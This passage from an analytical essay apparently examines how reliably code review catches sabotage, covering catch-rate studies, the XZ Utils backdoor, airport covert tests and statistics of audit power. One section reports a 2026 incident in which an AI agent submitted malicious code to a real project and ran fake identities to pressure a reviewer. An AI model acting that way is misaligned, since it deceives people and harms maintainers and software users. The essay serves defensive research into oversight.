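Paul and colleagues found nine factors that distinguished the two groups of reviews. The odds of a catch were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix. They were also higher when the reviewer had done more of the earlier reviews of that file, when the reviewer and the programmer had worked together on more reviews, when the review took longer, and when the file was more complex. The odds were lower when the change touched more directories, when the file had been changed more often before, when the file attracted more comments in the current review, and when the reviewer had done more reviews overall.

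Some of this agrees with the experiments, where experience made little difference among working developers. The Chromium OS reviewers who had done the most reviews were, if anything, slightly worse at catching flaws, and Paul and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or rushed. The finding about time is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured from the start of a review to its end, including days when nobody was reading.

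The result for frequently changed files may be misleading. If more people look at those files after release, they will find more of the flaws that reviewers missed, which makes b higher for those files. Reviewers would then seem worse at reviewing them even if they caught just as many flaws there as in other files.

The kind of flaw mattered a great deal:

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
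|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or faulty input checks | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues explain that reviewers can spot the first kinds from a few lines of code, but must run the program or understand much more of it to spot the others. That is plausible, and the differences are far too large to be chance, but the labels may exaggerate them. A reviewer who objects to a risky function has caught a "dangerous function". If the reviewer misses that function and it later lets an attacker overwrite memory, the researchers might classify the flaw as a memory error.

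The categories are also too broad to confirm the catch rate for any particular flaw. The SQL injection and the unchecked quantity in the vacation experiment were both failures to check input, but reviewers found the SQL injection about three times as often.

### How seldom reviewers mention security

In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined 432,585 review comments from four projects, two from OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and two from Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. A word search followed by manual checking found 614 comments that identified a security flaw, or about one in 700.

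This supports the view that everyday review resembles an experiment in which reviewers receive only a general request. It doesn't show that reviewers missed much. Most changes contain no security flaw, so careful reviewers of nearly clean code could produce the same figure as careless reviewers of bad code.

Yu and colleagues also tracked whether programmers resolved the flaws that reviewers raised. Reviewers had raised 539 of the 614 flaws. Programmers resolved 355 of these (66%) and left 161 unresolved (30%), while the outcome of the rest was unclear. They resolved 81% of the flaws when the reviewer proposed a specific fix, and 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem. The discussions included a reason for 97 of the unresolved flaws. In 44 of these cases somebody thought the flaw wasn't worth fixing yet, and in 33 the programmer and the reviewer disagreed.

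An experiment that counts every correct comment as a catch will overstate how many flaws review stops if some of those comments don't lead to a fix. The overstatement could be larger for sabotage, since a saboteur has a good reason to dispute the reviewer's comments.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In February 2024, a GitHub user called JiaT75 released a backdoored version of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that handles remote logins. According to Nealon's *Beneath the Mask* (2025), JiaT75 had spent two years earning the maintainers' trust with a large amount of legitimate work, and then merged the compromised version without needing anyone else to do it. The backdoor remained in place for about five weeks, until Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins had become slow and reported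 it publicly on 29 March.

The case shows that at least one real saboteur was as patient as the expert authors in the experiments. It also shows that sabotage can get through without a reviewer missing it. If a trusted contributor can merge a change alone, it makes no difference how often the project's reviewers would have caught such changes. In Chromium OS, reviewers caught more flaws when they had often worked with the programmer. That may hold for honest mistakes but not for sabotage, because a saboteur can build up a working relationship in order to exploit it.

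We can't get a miss rate from XZ Utils, because we don't know how many people read the relevant code closely enough to have had a chance of noticing the backdoor. We also can't treat five weeks as a typical time to discovery. If half of all backdoors slowed something down and were found within weeks, while the other half had no visible side effects and were never found, the records would contain only the first half, and it would look as if people always find backdoors quickly.

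### The July 2026 incident

Nobody has a complete record of what JiaT75 did or tried to do, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had records of attempted sabotage from the saboteur's side. It was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. AISI found no resulting harm.

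AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code, and adds that a member of the public had also become suspicious. Reuters (2026) identified this person as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to. Demir posted a public warning about the code. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted he was wrong, and he told Reuters that he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

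The project as a whole kept the code out. But we can't count this as a catch by a maintainer working alone, because we don't know what the maintainer would have done without the warning. Demir found the code only because he happened to be looking for something to work on. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

In the incident, Demir had correctly identified malicious code but still wavered when two apparent colleagues disagreed with him. Most of the experiments leave out such pressure, since no author tries to talk the reviewers out of their verdicts. If other reviewers give in to it, those experiments overstate how well review would stop sabotage.

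AISI could count the agents' actions because it had records of all 122 runs. AI companies can keep similar records, so when they discover one act of sabotage they can search for others. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Such searches reduce the number of undetected cases, but the people and programs that search the records can miss sabotage too. Nobody started reading what the agents had done until unusual network traffic alerted AISI in July.

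### Covert tests at airports

A covert test plants sabotage in a working system without telling the reviewers, much as one study mixed test mammograms into radiologists' normal workload. The testers know how many cases they planted, so they can count how many the reviewers missed.

The best-known results come from airport checkpoints run or overseen by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In 2015, HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover investigators carried fake explosives or prohibited weapons. They therefore failed about 96% of the tests, though most accounts give the figure as 95%.

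This figure comes from the press. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) told Congress that its covert audits contain classified or sensitive information. HSToday wrote of dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) reported tests at eight, so they may be describing different sets of tests.

Official sources do support the general picture. DHS OIG blamed weaknesses in screening on both technology failures and human error. Inspector General John Roth said TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Two years later, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment.

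TSA also tests screeners during normal work with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Comparing the two kinds of test might seem to show how much worse screeners perform when a test is secret.

The first obstacle is missing data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined results from 2009 to 2014 for *Aviation Security*. In each of those years, some airports did not send their projection results to TSA's national database, partly because of incompatible software. TSA therefore had no complete national detection rate to compare with the 95%.

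Even with complete data, the comparison would say little about secrecy, because the tests differ in so many other ways:

| | Covert test | Projected image |
|---|---|---|
| What the screeners face | A person with a hidden object | A picture added to an X-ray image |
| What can fail | Equipment, procedures or staff | The operator's reading of the image |
| Where the threat can be | On the body or in a bag | In a bag |

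Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* links the very high failure rates to body scanners, which play no part in threat image projection. Security Magazine describes a test in which staff missed an object taped to a man's back during a pat-down, a miss that better X-ray screening would not have prevented.

A checkpoint can fail nearly every covert test even if its staff are good at one part of the job. Suppose a scanner raises an alarm for a quarter of hidden objects, staff follow up on 80% of those alarms, and their searches find the object a quarter of the time. The checkpoint then stops only 5% of the testers.

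If operators did well on projected images while checkpoints failed covert tests, that would show that a good score on images doesn't guarantee a secure checkpoint. To show that secrecy caused the difference, TSA would also have to send the same objects through the same checkpoints with and without warning, as the blood lead study did when it sent laboratories the same samples both announced and disguised. An experiment in code review has the same limitation as projection because it hands every sabotaged change to a reviewer, so it can't detect a gap like the one in XZ Utils, where a contributor could merge a change alone.

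### Which parts of a miss rate records can check

Records of real misses are most useful for checking comparisons between kinds of flaw. If an experiment finds that reviewers miss access control flaws far more often than synchronisation flaws, a firm can check for the same pattern in its own records. If the pattern is absent, either the experiment is unrepresentative or one kind of missed flaw comes to light more often than the other. A single recorded miss is also enough to refute a claim that reviewers never miss a certain kind of flaw.

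A firm can also turn its past misses into test items. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes how the design software company Figma tested AI reviewers on 66 real vulnerabilities that had escaped its human reviewers and automated checks. The AI reviewers together caught 75.8% of them. Giving such flaws to human reviewers alongside planted ones would show whether the planted ones are unrealistically easy. The reviewers would have to be new to the code, and the firm should expect a low catch rate because it chose flaws that people had already missed.

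To check the miss rate, a firm has to estimate how many misses it doesn't know about. It can do this by comparing two separate searches, as in the version of error seeding without planted faults. Suppose its reviewers caught 180 flaws. In-house auditors later find 60 that the reviewers missed, outside researchers find 40, and 20 are on both lists. The firm knows of 80 misses, which suggests a catch rate of 69%. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total number of misses is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120, and the estimated catch rate falls to 60%.

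This works fairly well for ordinary flaws. For skilled sabotage, the estimate is probably still too high, because a change designed to escape notice is likely to be missing from both lists. Only a covert test can measure how much skilled sabotage reviewers miss at work, and its result applies only to sabotage similar to what the testers planted.

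## From a catch rate to the power of an audit

Auditing power is the chance that a firm's whole review process stops a real act of sabotage. A catch rate from an experiment helps estimate it, but the two can differ widely. In a small experiment, luck alone can cause a large gap.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose reviewers catch the sabotage in all 20 items of a study. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. It works equally well for reviewers who miss nothing. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent items is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

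m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Sam Bowman's three catches in Anthropic's audit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change our minds. The paper is about tests in which an AI model produces no harmful output, but its method also works for reviewers who catch every planted sabotage. We compare how likely that result would be under two different miss rates. Reviewers who miss 5% of sabotage would get a perfect score on 20 items 36% of the time, and reviewers who miss 10% would do so 12% of the time. A perfect score is therefore three times as likely from the better group, which is useful evidence. With miss rates of 0.5% and 1%, the figures are 90% and 82%, so a perfect score is almost no evidence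 about which group we have.

All of this requires knowing how many items there were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI developers, and notes that "0%" without a denominator may be a nonzero rate rounded down. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and a Google report counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, so neither number can go directly into a formula for independent trials.

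### Thirty reviewers and ten items

Studies of reviewers have the same problem. Suppose 30 reviewers each read the same ten sabotaged items and catch the sabotage in 180 of the 300 reviews. If those were 300 independent trials, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. But reviewers tend to catch and miss the same flaws, so the thirtieth review of an item adds much less information than the first.

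Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. With B reviews of each item, it is:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between reviews of the same item. It is 0 if they agree no more than reviews of different items do, and 1 if all reviewers get the same result on each item. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7. The 300 reviews then give as much information as about 31 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 17 points. Recruiting more reviewers would hardly help, because even unlimited reviews of the same ten items would give only as much information as 33 independent ones.

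A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for code. Reviewers of the vacation program found one flaw 65% of the time and the other 21%, which implies a correlation of about a third. Two flaws are far too few for a firm estimate, though.

Perfect scores are especially misleading when reviews cluster in this way. Suppose no reviewer can catch 10% of all possible sabotage, and every reviewer catches the rest. A study with ten items has a 35% chance of including none of the uncatchable sabotage. Its 30 reviewers would then make 300 catches out of 300, and the formula for independent trials would give a miss rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 10%.

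Reviews by the same person also resemble each other, because some people are better at the job. When every item gets the same number of reviews and every reviewer does the same number, we can add a term for this:

design effect = 1 + ρ₁(reviews per item − 1) + ρ₂(reviews per reviewer − 1)

Here is what 30 reviewers who read ten items each would be worth if the correlation within items (ρ₁) is 0.3 and the correlation within reviewers (ρ₂) is 0.1:

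| Different items in the study | Reviews of each item | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10.6 | 28 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.5 | 120 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.9 | 158 |

Every row uses the same amount of reviewing time. Most of the benefit comes from increasing the number of items from 10 to 100, which is fortunate because good sabotage takes a long time to write.

Ignoring the variation between items is an old mistake in psychology. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, looked at 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have treated their pictures or words as a sample from a larger population. None of the studies they knew of had done so. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, a proper analysis shrank the standardized effect by an average of 67% when 64 people saw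 16 stimuli, and by 17% when 16 people saw 64 stimuli.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) explains that a radiology study can generalize to new readers, to new cases or to both, depending on which it treats as random samples. It recommends at least four readers for a claim about both. In one of its examples, detecting a modest difference between two kinds of scan takes 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five, while 2,000 cases are not enough with three.

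By this standard, *Less is More* supports a claim about developers but not about vulnerabilities in general, because Braz and colleagues used only two. Anthropic's audit had one auditor, so it supports no claim about other auditors. A firm needs results that hold for both new reviewers and new items, because its reviewers and the sabotage they face will change from year to year.

### Adjusting for the mix of sabotage

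Even a large sample of items can be unrepresentative, because researchers choose their material for their own purposes. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of radiology studies, found that 67% of the studies selected cases using criteria beyond the disease in question, and 11 deliberately picked difficult cases. Only about half of the studies that selected cases in this way explicitly stated how they did so.

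If a study reports a separate catch rate for each kind of sabotage, a firm can recalculate the overall rate for the mix it expects:

overall catch rate = Σ w × p

For each kind of sabotage, p is the catch rate and w is the share of real sabotage that the firm expects to be of that kind. The shares add up to 100%. Suppose a study planted 100 items of three kinds, and a firm thinks the real mix would be different:

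| Kind of sabotage | Catch rate (p) | Share in the study | Share expected at work (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that leaks data | 90% (45 of 50) | 50% | 30% |
| Missing check | 60% (24 of 40) | 40% | 40% |
| Altered calculation | 30% (3 of 10) | 10% | 30% |
| **Overall catch rate** | | **72%** | **60%** |

The study's reviewers caught 72% of what the researchers planted, but the same reviewers would catch 60% of what the firm expects to face.

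Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If each item had one review by a different person, the margin of error rises from about 8 points to about 11, and nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the ten altered calculations. Reviewers caught three of those ten, which is consistent with a true catch rate between 7% and 65%. Researchers who expect others to reweight their results should plant a reasonable number of every kind of sabotage, including kinds they consider rare.

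Firms seldom know the real mix, so they should report the whole range, which in this example runs from 30% if every saboteur alters calculations to 90% if every saboteur leaks data. Partial knowledge narrows the range. If a firm is confident that altered calculations make up no more than half of the sabotage, the lowest possible catch rate rises to 45%, for a mix of half altered calculations and half missing checks. But if a saboteur knows the reviewers' weaknesses and can choose any type of sabotage, the relevant figure is still 30%.

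Some real sabotage may also be of a kind the study never planted. If that kind makes up 20% of real sabotage and reviewers catch 60% of the rest, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Reweighting can't narrow that range, because the study provides no catch rate for the unplanted kind.

### Changes that nobody reviews

At work, some changes go in without a review, and some warnings lead nowhere. The catch rate is therefore only one of three numbers that decide whether a firm stops sabotage:

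chance of stopping sabotage = share reviewed × catch rate × chance that someone acts on the alarm

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) has good data on the share of pull requests that humans review. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere, studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. As AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

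If reviewers catch 60% of the sabotage they see and someone acts on 90% of their alarms, the company's auditing power is 0.68 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 37%. It would have been 48% before the fall in reviewing. An experiment on the company's reviewers would have given the same catch rate before and after the fall.

Auditing power may have been lower than 37%, because many reviews were thin. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were approved without comment throughout. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, or no reading at all. If none of them involved reading, only 21% of changes got a real review, and auditing power was 11%. Company records can't show where the true figure falls between 11% and 37%, but a covert test could.

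He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but is little evidence about sabotage, which may never be discovered. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. They might catch some of what people no longer read, but nobody tested them on sabotage.

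The share reviewed varies so much between workplaces that a firm should take it from its own records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found visible human participation in 15.9% of AI agents' pull requests to popular open-source projects, though maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace. The share reviewed there may be rising. Among the projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that accepted agents' pull requests, 34% merged all of them without review in May 2025, but by February 2026 that had fallen to 13%.

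At AI companies, the share may be very low. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that staff regularly answer independent auditors' questions, without AI help, about work they have approved, to find out whether anyone understands it. Such an audit could expose approvals that involved no real review, though it wouldn't measure a catch rate.

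Strictly, the review rate in the formula should be the rate for sabotaged changes, which can differ from the rate for all changes, as in the XZ Utils case. If our company reviews 68% of all changes but only 40% of sabotaged ones, its auditing power is 22%.

The chance that someone acts is the least studied of the three numbers, and the 90% here is an assumption. Programmers in the OpenStack and Qt projects resolved 66% of the security flaws that reviewers raised. Using 66% instead of 90% lowers the result from 37% to 27%. If the study counted only changes that reviewers blocked, the catch rate already includes the chance that someone acts, and a firm shouldn't multiply by it again.

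The three numbers also affect each other. If the company orders its reviewers to cover every change but gives them no extra time, each change gets 32% less attention. If catches follow the detection curve with no ceiling, the catch rate then drops from 60% to 46%. Auditing power rises to only 42%, instead of the 54% it would reach if the catch rate stayed at 60%.

### Second reviewers

A firm can also have two people review each change and block it if either raises an alarm. (Requiring a majority vote instead can increase misses.) If each reviewer misses 40% of sabotage, the pair will miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, only if their misses are independent.

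Suppose instead that 20% of sabotaged items are impossible for any reviewer to catch, and that each reviewer independently misses 25% of the rest. One reviewer still misses 40%, which is the impossible 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%. Two reviewers together miss 25%, which is the same 20% plus a sixteenth of the remaining 80%.

| Reviewers | Missed if reviewers are independent | Missed if 20% of items defeat everyone |
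|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

Real items vary in difficulty by degrees, as in the item-response model, so there is seldom a sharp line between impossible items and the rest. But the example does imply a realistic correlation between two reviews of the same item, 0.375, which is close to the figure for the vacation program.

Researchers can estimate the impossible share by giving each item to two reviewers who work separately. With M₁ for the share that a single reviewer misses and M₂ for the share that both miss, it is:

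(M₂ − M₁²) / (1 − 2M₁ + M₂)

Here that is 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%. If a study reports only M₁, a firm cannot work out what a second reviewer would add.

At the company with 37% auditing power, adding a second reviewer to every reviewed change would raise the catch rate from 60% to 75% and auditing power to 46%, but would take 68 extra reviews per 100 changes. Reviewing the 32 changes that currently get no review would take only 32 extra reviews and raise auditing power to 54%, provided the company hires enough people to keep the quality up. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently and wrongly flags 10% of clean changes, two together flag 19%.

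A second reviewer helps most when they miss different flaws from the first. People and AI models missed different flaws in Redwood's test, so a person and an AI may together catch more than two people would. Running the same AI again adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times, in 42 combinations of model, instructions and data. In the typical combination, the ten ratings were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The paper estimates that even an unlimited number of ratings would be equivalent to between one and about three independent ones. These were classification tasks, not code reviews, but a firm that asks one model for ten opinions can expect it to repeat most of its mistakes.

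### Repeated attempts

A saboteur who tries more than once gives reviewers more chances. If each attempt has a probability p of getting caught, the chance that reviewers catch at least one of n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a catch rate of 60% and five attempts, the formula gives a 99% chance of catching at least one, which makes a mediocre catch rate look excellent. But the formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by one saboteur probably aren't, because the same person has the same skills and habits each time and may rely on the same kind of flaw.

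Suppose 20% of saboteurs always produce sabotage that no reviewer catches, and reviewers catch each attempt by the others 75% of the time. The catch rate for a single attempt is still 60%. After five attempts, reviewers have caught about 80% of saboteurs at least once, and further attempts barely change that figure because the remaining 20% are never caught and can go on doing damage.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through, if p is the chance of success. With five independent attempts and a 40% chance of success each time, it is 92%. With the mixture of saboteurs it is 81%, because the weaker saboteurs more often fail every time. Assuming independence therefore makes a firm overestimate its chance of exposing a saboteur and underestimate its chance of keeping out every piece of sabotage. In both cases, we assume that a saboteur can carry on after getting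 caught.

The outcome of one attempt may also affect later ones. Reviewers who have just caught sabotage will probably read the next change more carefully, and a saboteur who has just failed may try something else. An experiment that gives each reviewer one item can't measure either effect.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, since a thousand copies may all go wrong in the same way. If reviewers can't recognise it, a thousand attempts may give them little more chance of catching the model than one attempt would. To measure how much repeated attempts help reviewers, researchers should plant several items from each saboteur and report both the share of items caught and the share of saboteurs caught at least once.
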